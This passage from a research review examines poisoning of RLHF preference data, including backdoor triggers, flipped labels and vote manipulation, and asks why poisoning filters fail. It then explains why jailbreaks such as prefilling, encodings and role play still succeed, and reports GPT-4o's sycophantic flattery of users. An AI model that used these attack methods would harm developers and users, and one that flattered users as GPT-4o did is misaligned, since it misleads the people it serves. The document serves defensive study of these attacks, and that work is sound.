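Training the policy on new prompts, rather than those in the preference data, should block many backdoors because PPO can't reward misbehaviour after a trigger that its prompts never contain. This won't help if the trigger also occurs in ordinary prompts, like a common word or the current year, or if the attack has no trigger. DPO doesn't allow this option because it trains on the preference pairs themselves. Rando and Tramèr never ran PPO on new prompts, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

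Developers can also collect data in rounds, with people labelling answers from the latest version of the model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this because a policy may start to produce unusual answers that the earlier data didn't cover. Rando and Tramèr note that in a later round, people would have given low ratings to the useless answers their policies produced.

Repeated rounds of feedback collection are less useful against a deliberate attack. Honest annotators can't correct a backdoor if they never write the trigger, and each round gives a hostile annotator another chance to reward it. If the first round raised compliance on triggered prompts from one in a thousand to one in fifty, 2,000 triggered prompts in the next round would produce about 40 compliant answers instead of two. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) designed an attack on online RLHF, which collects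 feedback during training, and showed in theory and experiments that false preferences can mislead it.

A later round of completely clean DPO suppressed the SFT backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, but *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) reports a much weaker effect. In its experiment, Llama-3 8B was fine-tuned on a dialogue dataset with 500 poisoned samples, then trained on 10,000 clean examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table gives success rates for three attacks.

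| Attack | No further training | Clean DPO | Clean safety reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.3% | 85.1% | 50.8% |
| B | 66.4% | 66.4% | 49.3% |
| C | 87.1% | 83.0% | 77.0% |

DPO had almost no effect on the attacks, and all three still worked about half the time or more after PPO. The experiment covered only one model, one dataset and one amount of poison, so PPO may not outperform DPO elsewhere. Still, a developer can't assume that a round of training on clean safety data will remove the effects of poisoned data from an earlier round.

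### Feedback from ordinary users

Developers who train on feedback from users give up most control over who supplies it. In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, the content the attacker planted through votes needed no trigger, so it could appear in anyone's conversations. The attacker's prompts also overcame the difficulty of getting a model to generate the false text, which Qwen2.5-7B produced in 47% of attempts and Zephyr-7B in 68%.

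Hillel and colleagues mostly used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad and so can use a thumbs-up directly. They trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. In multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model then chose the false claim 51% to 65% of the time, depending on the attacker's prompt, up from 5% before training. DPO was much less affected, at 11% with the same amount of poison, although they call the two results comparable.

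Multiple-choice questions also exaggerate the danger. When Hillel and colleagues asked open-ended questions about the invented facts or false financial news, the KTO model kept giving its original answers, even when 40% of its 5,000 training examples were poisoned. It gave false answers 16% of the time when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned. The DPO model gave false answers 5% of the time at the standard dose.

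In a separate test, Hillel and colleagues put the false answers directly into the training data, as an attacker with access to the dataset could. At a 10% poisoning rate, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers. This suggests that preventing attackers from writing the answers protects strongly against planted facts. The protection was much weaker for code, where feedback alone led the model to write an insecure pattern in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already does sometimes is easier than teaching it something new.

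A provider could ignore votes on conversations where the user dictated the answer, or limit the number of votes it accepts from each account. Hillel and colleagues didn't test either defence, and they note that commercial services may have safeguards they couldn't study.

User feedback can also change a deployed model when no one is attacking it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account, says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal,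 which had been limiting sycophancy.

This was an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell how much the votes contributed. The failure of the checks is better documented. Offline tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve the release measured sycophancy. In a small user trial, OpenAI looked at votes, preferences and usage, and people seemed to like the new model. Such a trial is a poor test for sycophancy because users may approve of a sycophantic model. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

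Honest users can have this effect because they tend to prefer agreeable answers. Adding more users with the same preference wouldn't fix the problem.

### Feedback from another model

In Constitutional AI and similar methods, a language model replaces the human annotators and compares answers using written principles. This removes the risk of hostile annotators but gives more power to anyone who can change the principles or the labelling model. For example, *Reverse Constitutional AI* (2026) replaces the usual principles with four that describe malicious behaviour, then uses a similar process to produce harmful training data automatically.

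The demonstration doesn't show whether an insider could do this unnoticed. Labels that were all malicious would be easy to spot, but a small change affecting one topic might not be. A majority vote among copies of the same labelling model wouldn't help, because the copies would share any flaw or backdoor.

### When the training software changes the labels

Collecting preference data carefully gives no protection if the training software changes the labels afterwards, as in Entezami and Naseh's attack. Their malicious platform uses a small classifier to find pairs containing hate speech about gender, race, origin, sexuality, religion or age, then flips their labels.

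The reward model's overall accuracy is an even weaker sign of the attack when the platform flips only some of these pairs. Flipping half of them lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 66.0% in a reward model based on GPT-2, and from 65.7% to 62.7% in one based on DistilBERT. Entezami and Naseh report that the attack can steer a language model towards hateful text, although these reward models are tiny by current standards.

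Tampering with a popular tool could affect many developers, since the open-source RLHF library TRL had more than 8 million downloads when Entezami and Naseh wrote their paper. A customer could train a second reward model with independent software and compare the two on the topics that matter most. Accuracy well below 50% on one topic would be hard to explain as ordinary noise. Entezami and Naseh didn't include this defence in their experiments.

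### Looking for poison in the finished dataset

A filter might find poisoned preference data before training. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested three kinds of filter that had worked in image classification. They poisoned 5% of the harmless-base dataset with a trigger and trained models on it with DPO.

Spectral filtering uses a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers in its last layer that represent each example. If $h_i$ is the embedding of example i, $\bar h$ is the average embedding and v is the direction in which the embeddings vary most, the suspicion score is

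$$s_i = \big(v\cdot(h_i - \bar h)\big)^2$$

In an image classifier, the trigger strongly predicts a wrong label, so the network amplifies the trigger's signal, and the representations of poisoned images move away from the others along a direction v. Removing the examples that lie farthest along v then removes most of the poison. Pathmanathan and colleagues found no such separation in language models, even when the backdoor worked.

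The size of the shift needed may explain why. If a share ε of the examples moves by a vector d, the variance in that direction grows by ε(1 − ε)‖d‖². If the embeddings otherwise vary little in that direction, v will line up with the poison only when

$$\|d\| > \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}$$

where λ is the largest variance in the clean data. At a 5% poisoning rate, the trigger has to shift the embeddings by about 4.6 standard deviations of the clean data's widest variation. At 0.5%, it has to shift them by about 14. A short string at the end of a long conversation may not do that, especially when the conversations cover many topics.

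Another filter groups examples by their gradients, on the assumption that effective poison forms small, isolated clusters early in training. Pathmanathan and colleagues sorted the gradients into five or ten clusters, but the only clusters that were mostly poisoned contained between one and five examples. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a DPO pair reverses the direction of its gradient. Since varied data already has gradients pointing in many directions, the flipped pair may look like an honest pair that teaches something else.

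The last filter removes the examples with the highest loss, on the theory that a model keeps getting poisoned examples wrong. Removing the top 10% missed most of the flipped pairs, and a similar filter had also failed in Wu and colleagues' tests on reward models. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the flips that the attacker had selected for influence but did poorly against random flips, so a developer would have to know which kind of attack to expect.

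Similar filters have done little better on newer attacks involving images. *The Alignment Illusion* reports that the best of its four detectors caught 23.8% of poisoned pairs while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. If it did equally well on harmless-base with 212 flipped pairs, it would flag about 50 of them along with 2,100 clean pairs, and miss the other 162. *DPOison-VL* (2026) tested DPO on models that read both images and text, and found that two filters based on embeddings or similar features caught only a small fraction of the poison. Compressing the images before training forced the attacker to use more poison, but the attack still succeeded.

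### Do newer filters work better?

The most promising filter for preference labels compares each training pair with a small set of trusted examples. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how much each pair raises the reward model's loss on that set:

$$\mathcal{I}_i = -\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

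Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on training pair i, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on the trusted set, and H is a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves. A large positive value means that giving the pair more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted set. Calculating this exactly for a large model would take too much computation, so Min and colleagues approximate H and compress each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

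The method was tested on 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, with 6.6% of the labels flipped to favour longer answers in one version and 4.2% flipped to favour sycophantic answers in another. It found the flipped pairs better than GPT-4o and several outlier detectors did. Its trusted set for sycophancy contained only 171 examples. People judged 47 of 100 pairs it flagged in the original data to be mislabelled. Annotators disagree about more than a third of Anthropic's comparisons, so part of that figure is probably ordinary disagreement.

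These flips had no trigger, and a trigger could defeat the method. In the toy reward model described earlier, training can fit ordinary and triggered prompts separately. After training, a triggered pair has no influence on a trusted set without the trigger, so the formula gives it a score of zero. Real networks share more between the two kinds of prompt, which may leave some signal. But to be sure of catching the backdoor, the developer would need to know the trigger already and include it in the trusted set.

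Other recent cleaning methods target honest mistakes. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) benchmarks 13 ways to clean noisy preference data across several datasets, models and training algorithms. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trains two reward models that select reliable data for each other, and reports gains of up to 9.9 points on RewardBench when 40% of the labels are noisy. However, both reward models might learn the same trigger, and each would then pass poisoned pairs to the other. Robust versions of DPO's loss are also designed for random mistakes, not coordinated ones.

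The best detection figures come from *TraceGuard* (2026), which filters training data that combines several media, such as images and text. The filter checks whether different features rank the same examples as suspicious. It caught at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 poisoned datasets, while three other filters averaged 47%, 37% and 7%. Those datasets didn't contain preference pairs, so we don't know whether the method would find flipped labels.

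Even a filter that catches 90% of flipped labels might not be enough. If an attacker flipped 5% of the labels in harmless-base, the filter would leave about 213 in place, which is about as many as it took to damage Rando and Tramèr's reward model, though not enough to damage their policy.

### Is a percentage the right measure?

Poisoning a given percentage of a dataset takes the attacker much more work when the dataset is larger. The table compares harmless-base, which has 42,537 pairs, with a dataset of a million pairs.

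| | 42,537 pairs | 1,000,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped pairs at 0.5% | about 213 | 5,000 |
| Flipped pairs at 5% | about 2,127 | 50,000 |
| Share made up by 213 flipped pairs | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Share made up by 2,127 flipped pairs | 5% | 0.2% |

Someone who labelled 200 pairs a day could produce 2,127 in about 11 days, but would need 250 working days to produce 50,000. Collecting more honest data can defend a model if an attack's success depends on the percentage of pairs that are poisoned, but not if it depends on the number of poisoned pairs.

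Souly and colleagues found that in pre-training and SFT, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In pre-training, 250 poisoned documents worked in every model, but 100 weren't enough. Those 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In SFT, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate, and they saw the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

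Souly and colleagues' SFT result may not apply to a dataset like harmless-base. For every poisoned example, they included one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger. The extra clean data consisted of harmless tasks, which don't directly train the model against complying with harmful requests. In harmless-base, most of the clean data teaches the model to be safe, so adding more of it might counteract the backdoor more strongly. They also didn't test reward models, PPO or DPO.

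The closest evidence from preference training is Hillel and colleagues' experiment with false financial news. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false claim in 73% of multiple-choice questions, versus 34% for a model trained without poison. They suggest that most ordinary feedback doesn't cancel the poison because it concerns other subjects. The toy reward model gives a similar prediction for backdoors.

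Rando and Tramèr reached the opposite conclusion for PPO, but the runs they compared also used different reward models. Nika and colleagues' theoretical lower bounds don't resolve the question either, because they apply only to simplified policies.

A direct test would keep the same 212 flipped pairs, increase the number of clean pairs from 10,000 to a million, and train a reward model and a policy at each size. Until someone runs it, a developer would be safer limiting each annotator or user to a fixed number of pairs than to a fixed share of the dataset. A 1% limit allows 425 pairs in harmless-base but 10,000 in a dataset of a million.

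## Why do jailbreaks still work on models trained with RLHF?

Keeping poison out of the training data doesn't prevent jailbreaks, which also work on models trained entirely on honest feedback. Researchers have blamed conflicts between training goals, safety data that covers too few kinds of prompt, errors in the learned reward, and training that changes only the first few words of an answer. Each explanation involves a different part of the pipeline. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the causes of these failures as still insufficiently understood.

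### Conflicting goals and narrow safety data

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations. The first, competing objectives, is that a model learns to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt on which these goals conflict. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a harmful request in a form it never learned to refuse.

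"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested 30 kinds of prompt on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and labelled the answers by hand. The table shows how often two of the models complied.

| Type of prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Asks for an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
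| Asks for a neutral greeting as the opening | 6% | 0% |
| Forbids the usual wording of a refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Encourages the usual wording of a refusal | 0% | 0% |
| Request and answer in a text encoding | 34% | 38% |
| Several types combined | 94% | 81% |
| Most effective type for each request | 100% | 100% |

The neutral greeting and the reversed rules, which served as controls, had little or no effect, so extra instructions alone don't explain why the successful prompts worked.

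The two-answer formula from the discussion of the KL penalty shows how such a conflict could arise. In the earlier example with β at 0.5, a 2-point reward for refusing cut compliance from 50% to 2%. If the reward model also deducts 1.5 points because refusing breaks a harmless instruction about wording, compliance rises to 27%. If the requested opening also raises the reference model's compliance to 90%, the trained model's compliance rises to 77%.

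Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the RLHF objective. InstructGPT's version included a KL penalty and a loss on ordinary pre-training text, so they argue that some trade-off between safety and pre-training is built in and that larger models won't remove it. But the size of the trade-off depends on how heavily the objective weights each term. In the example, raising the reward for refusing from 2 points to 4 would reduce compliance from 77% to 6%, though it might also make the model refuse more harmless requests.

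The evidence for mismatched generalisation comes partly from comparing models. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% of the encoded requests, mostly because it couldn't understand them. GPT-4 could read them and complied with 34%. Its greater ability made it more vulnerable to this attack, but not to every attack. The most effective role-play prompt worked 97% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of the time on GPT-4.

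Claude v1.3 never complied with the role-play prompts, and Wei and colleagues point to evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. The model also refused a harmless request presented in the same way. Training against this type of jailbreak seems to have worked while making the model somewhat less helpful, but the model remained vulnerable to the other types.

These were commercial models, so Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect or change their training. Their evidence is that the two explanations helped them design prompts that worked on models from 2023. Their most effective prompts combined both kinds of attack, so the success rates of those prompts can't show which explanation matters more. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also tests combined attacks, on the hypothesis that a model that resists several techniques separately may fail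 when they are combined.

### Did training reward the wrong answer?

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, argue that jailbreaks succeed on prompts where training ranked a harmful answer above a harmless one. Outsiders rarely have access to the reward model, so Xie and colleagues infer the ranking from how training changed the policy. They use the implicit reward, log(π/$\pi_{\text{ref}}$), which is the logarithm of the ratio ρ that appears in DPO's loss. For a harmless answer $y_s$ and a harmful answer $y_h$, they define

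$$\text{ReGap}(x) = \log\frac{\pi(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid x)}$$

In the text-message example, training raised the probability of refusing from 0.70 to about 0.95. ReGap is then about 2, which matches the difference between the reward model's scores at β = 1. If an attacker rewords the request and the trained model refuses no more often than the reference model, ReGap is zero, and safety training had no effect on that prompt. A negative value means training favoured the harmful answer. Xie and colleagues treat any value near or below zero as a sign of a misspecified reward.

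Xie and colleagues first checked ReGap on five models with universal jailbreak backdoors like Rando and Tramèr's. ReGap was negative on about 20% of harmful prompts without a trigger, about 40% with triggers from the other models, and nearly 99% with the model's own trigger. The last figure is less impressive than it looks because they took the harmful answers from the triggered model's own output, so those answers were bound to be likely when the trigger was present.

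The jailbreak test is more informative. It used an automated attack that searches for additions to a prompt that lower ReGap, and it compared ReGap with the older measure, which is based only on how likely the harmful answer is. On Vicuna-13b, ReGap ranked a successful jailbreak above a failed one 97% of the time, compared with 82% for the older measure. Prompts with a negative ReGap almost always worked. Without a reference model, the attack's success rate against Llama2-7b-chat fell to zero.

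ReGap stayed positive on every attacked prompt for Llama2-7b-chat but was negative on nearly half for the other models. The attack succeeded within ten attempts on 10.6% of test requests to Llama2-7b-chat, compared with 94.2% for Vicuna-13b. Llama 2's chat models went through RLHF, whereas Vicuna learned from example conversations, so the results are better evidence of the limits of imitation than of errors in a reward model trained on preferences.

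About 5% of single attempts on Llama2-7b-chat still succeeded, even though every gap was positive. This can happen because ReGap measures how far training moved the model, not how it behaves afterwards. If a jailbreak makes the reference model comply 90% of the time and the trained model comply 60% of the time, ReGap is about 1.8. Training moved the model in the right direction but not far enough, so the remedy might be longer training or a smaller β rather than a more accurate reward model.

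A negative ReGap could mean that the reward model scored the two answers wrongly, or that PPO training included no similar prompts. A developer with access to the reward model could find out which by using it to score the same answers. If the harmless answer scores higher, the fault is in policy optimisation or its choice of prompts.

This account connects jailbreaks with poisoning. Xie and colleagues list noisy labels, unfamiliar prompts and deliberately poisoned feedback as causes of misspecification, and describe jailbreaks as backdoors that arise naturally. Better labels could therefore help against both, but only on prompts the data covers.

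### Safety in the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that models are vulnerable because safety training mostly teaches them to begin with a refusal and barely changes how they would continue a harmful answer. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment.

To measure it, they took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then fed these answers to a safety-trained model and its pre-trained version, and compared the two models' predictions for each next token. At position k, the divergence is

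$$D_k = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

where $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position k. In both the Llama 2 and Gemma families, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted the next words much as the untrained one did.

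Starting the response with a refusal was enough to make models without safety training look fairly safe. When Qi and colleagues supplied an apologetic refusal as the opening, the pre-trained Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and Gemma-7B's fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pre-training had already taught these models that a response that begins with a refusal usually continues to refuse, so safety training could succeed on ordinary tests by changing only the opening.

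An attacker can exploit shallow alignment by supplying the first words of the model's answer, a technique called prefilling. Anyone running an open model can do this, and some commercial services have allowed it. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time after five prefilled harmful tokens and 57.0% of the time after 40. Shallow alignment would also explain why automated attacks often optimise prompts only to produce an agreeable opening, and why changing the randomness of sampling can be enough to get a harmful answer. Su and colleagues cite the sampling weakness as evidence that models can still produce harmful answers after safety training.

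The sampling barrier helps explain how RLHF produces this pattern. Qi and colleagues point out that a policy that has learned to open with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so training can't penalise what would follow. SFT has a similar gap because people don't naturally write answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. The barrier that blocks poisoned rewards therefore also blocks the accurate rewards that would train the policy to recover from a harmful opening.

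The KL penalty averages over the policy's own answers, so changing what follows an opening that the policy never writes would add almost nothing to the penalty. The low divergence at later positions therefore doesn't show that the penalty prevented larger changes there, because training provided little signal to make them.

To test whether deeper alignment would help, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on "safety recovery examples". These came from 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, they trained the model to give the refusal after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness.

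| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised prompt, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised prompt, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Altered sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The divergence at later positions rose as intended, and the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Prefilling became much less effective, unsurprisingly, since the training examples closely resembled that attack. Resistance to optimised prompts improved less, but this improvement is better evidence for the broader claim because those attacks change the request instead of the answer.

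Another experiment links shallow alignment to poisoning. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned safe models on 100 harmful requests that contained a trigger and were paired with compliant answers, plus 100 requests without the trigger that were paired with refusals. Ordinary SFT planted a backdoor that worked 90.9% of the time in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 82.3% in Gemma-1.1-7B-IT. A modified loss that strongly limited changes to the first five tokens of the answer reduced those rates to 10.9% and 1.9%. It hardly affected learning on two of three harmless tasks, but on the third, a set of maths problems, Llama's accuracy was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% under ordinary SFT. This protection would probably be weaker against a backdoor whose harm appears later in the answer.

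### Is shallow alignment inevitable?

Some later work treats shallowness as a consequence of the training objective. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses an objective that trades expected harm against KL divergence. Let $h_t$ be the harm expected from the whole answer once the model has written its first t tokens. The contribution of position t to the gradient of expected harm is

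$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The covariance is taken over the possible tokens at position t. If every token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and there is no training signal at that position. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which harm is already determined, and concludes that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well they are optimised.

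That conclusion is too strong if a model can still recover after a harmful opening. Suppose the reference model recovers 1% of the time, the reward model scores such answers as harmless, and a harmful answer lowers the reward by 1 point. At β = 0.1, the exact solution of the RLHF objective recovers more than 99% of the time. The standard objective therefore favours recovery unless the opening alone makes the answer harmful. The sampling barrier may still keep PPO from learning to recover. Young's result for the trained model also assumes that avoiding harm has a small weight relative to the KL penalty, which corresponds to a large β.

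Young's remedy supplies the missing openings. It adds a penalty at every position for failing to start a recovery, measured on harmful openings chosen by the developer. Past the harm horizon, if the reference model would begin a recovery with probability $p_0$ and the penalty has strength μ at every position, the new probability is

$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \mu\right)$$

With $p_0$ at 1% and μ at 5, the model would begin to recover 60% of the time. But the formula covers only the first word or token of a recovery, so the rest of the answer may still be unsafe.

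*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) offers an explanation for SFT and DPO, which train on fixed answers. Once a refusal has begun, the pre-trained model already predicts its continuation well, so later words get a weaker training signal. In SFT, a token with probability p receives a push of 1 − p on its raw score. An opening word with a probability of 0.05 gets a push of 0.95, while a later word with a probability of 0.9 gets only 0.1. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen et al.) also reports that the training signal weakens over the course of the answer.

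The proof by Lyu and colleagues assumes that later tokens have probabilities close to 1. In the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but levelled off around 0.5, which is low enough for training to still push substantially on later tokens. Their mechanism probably explains why later tokens change less, but not why they would hardly change at all.

The preference data may add to the problem. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues) found that the signal separating preferred from rejected answers is often concentrated in the early tokens. A reward model trained on such data could learn to judge an answer largely by how it begins.

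Lyu and colleagues also dispute that depth is the right goal. They inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and asked the model to continue. With a 25-token passage, the attack worked 76.6% of the time on Llama-2-7b-Chat after further SFT on ordinary refusals, and 18.4% after training on recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues. Training on the most damaging insertions reduced the success rate to 2.7%. Recovery examples therefore helped considerably against an attack they weren't designed for, but didn't fully prevent it. The attack requires control over the model's answer, which an ordinary chat user doesn't have.

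*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead keeps the safety decision early. Its model assesses the request before answering, and the KL divergence is spread across this assessment, peaking near the decision and then fading. *ShallowDefend* argues that this avoids relying on a fragile refusal at the start. The divergence profile alone can't show that, because an attacker might be able to manipulate the assessment instead.

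### What would more data, better rewards or another optimiser change?

The explanations lead to different expectations about how to improve RLHF. The table combines the researchers' own predictions with what their proposed mechanisms imply.

| Explanation | More preference data | A better reward model | A different optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Little help if the goals still conflict | Helps if it values safety over obedience | Little help if the objective stays the same |
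| Mismatched generalisation | Helps if it covers new kinds of prompt | Helps if training includes those prompts | Little help without new prompts |
| Reward misspecification | Helps if it corrects wrong rankings | Helps directly | May exploit the errors more thoroughly |
| Shallow alignment | Ordinary refusals help little, recovery examples help more | Little help if the policy never samples harmful openings | Helps if it trains on harmful openings |

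These explanations disagree most about whether a better reward model would help. If wrong rankings cause jailbreaks, correcting them should make a model safer, but if alignment is shallow, even a perfect reward model will leave the later tokens of a response mostly unchanged. A developer could test this by training two policies that differ only in the accuracy of their reward models, then attacking both with reworded requests and with prefilled answers. If the more accurate reward model improved resistance only to reworded requests, that would suggest that reward errors and shallow alignment cause different failures.

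The predictions about optimisers conflict too. Young's theorem implies that better optimisation of the standard objective won't deepen alignment, while the exact solution suggests that it could if the optimiser explored harmful openings. A developer could also supply these openings through DPO, by writing preference pairs in which both answers begin harmfully and only the chosen one recovers. Lyu and colleagues' analysis implies that ordinary preference pairs wouldn't have this effect. DPO can learn from answers that the policy would never write, which could help developers teach recovery but also makes DPO easier to poison.

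## Which training choices reduce jailbreaks, and by how much?

Researchers have tried changing the preference data, the reward and the optimiser, mostly in open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some changes lowered attack success rates by tens of percentage points. But several studies count any harmful request as an attack, even an undisguised one, so their figures may overstate how well a model resists jailbreaks. A model can learn to refuse plain requests and still comply with reworded ones, as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 did in Wei and colleagues' tests.

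### Do jailbreaks belong in the preference data?

If jailbreaks work because safety training covers too few kinds of prompt, adding jailbreaks to the training data should help. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) trained four open models in a way that fits this idea. They first used SFT to teach each model to write out its reasoning before answering, with safety examples mixed in. They then sampled several of the model's answers to harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes jailbreaks. Another language model scored how harmful each answer was, and the researchers made preference pairs from answers whose scores were far enough apart. Finally, they trained on these pairs with a version of DPO that weights the reasoning and the final answer separately.

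The models were tested on SorryBench, which rewrites harmful requests in 20 ways, including persuasive framing, encodings and translation. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over those rewritings.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 39.7% | 32.0% | 33.6% | 41.0% |
| SFT with safety examples | 26.0% | 11.3% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
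| SFT with safety examples, then DPO | 9.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| SFT with safety examples and reasoning | 7.6% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| SFT with safety examples and reasoning, then weighted DPO | 3.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

In the models that had already learned to reason about safety, preference training removed between 55% and 92% of the remaining successful jailbreaks. The results don't show how much of this reduction came from training on jailbreak prompts. Measuring that would require a second set of models given the same preference training on plainly worded requests instead.

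The averages also include encoded requests, which rarely worked even on the pre-trained models (0.3% to 4.1% of the time), probably because those models couldn't decode them. A more capable model might understand them and comply more often. Translation was a more serious weakness. After safety SFT and ordinary DPO, Llama-2-7B complied with 26.4% of translated requests but only 5.8% of those in an altered writing style.

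### The model's own answers or a stronger model's?

Developers who use DPO often take the chosen answer from a stronger model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that this can make a model less safe. They gave six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the same mixture of general and safety SFT, then built preference pairs for 10,000 safety prompts in seven ways. They trained each model on each set with DPO and tested it on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows averages over the six models, calculated from their separate results.

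| How the pairs were made | Rated 5 by GPT-4o | Contained no refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen answer preferred to the model's own | 56.5% | 85.7% |
| Larger model's answer preferred to the model's own | 54.8% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o's answer preferred to the model's own | 53.8% | 77.3% |
| Best and worst answers from six models | 28.3% | 63.2% |
| Original pairs labelled by people | 25.7% | 73.7% |
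| Best and worst answers from eleven models | 22.2% | 36.3% |
| Best and worst of the model's own answers | 14.3% | 54.2% |

A reward model picked the best and worst answers in the three rows that mention them. Training on a model's own answers produced the safest version of all six models, as rated by GPT-4o. When Wang and colleagues built pairs from general prompts in the same ways, average scores on general benchmarks differed by at most two points. A developer who compared the data sources only on general ability would therefore have seen no reason to avoid the stronger model's answers.

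The 40-point gap between GPT-4o's answers and the model's own overstates how much it matters which model wrote the answers, because GPT-4o's answer always counted as the better one, without a check that it was safer. The three methods that used a reward model allow a fairer comparison. In those, using the model's own answers lowered the jailbreak success rate by 8 to 14 points.

The result also depends on how success is measured. Training on the eleven-model pool did as well as or better than training on a model's own answers in every model when the measure was whether an answer contained a stock refusal phrase. Models trained on their own answers apparently often avoided serious harm without refusing outright, and an answer rated 4 for harm would still have counted as safe. Their average harm rating was still lower, at 1.8 against 2.1 for the pool, so the advantage of training on a model's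 own answers is probably real but modest.

Wang and colleagues think mixed pairs let a model learn style instead of safety. With GPT-4o's answers marked as chosen, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate nearly all the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Once the loss is that low, further training on the pairs changes the model little. If GPT-4o and the model being trained both refuse a request, but GPT-4o's refusal reads more smoothly, the model mostly learns to write more smoothly.

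But they couldn't find the stylistic cue. In one test on pairs with human-chosen answers, the success rate was 51%. It was 49% after they matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers, 60% after they removed odd formatting, and 53% after they matched how relevant the answers were. Pairs that were very hard to tell apart didn't produce the safest models either, perhaps because they contained too little information about safety.

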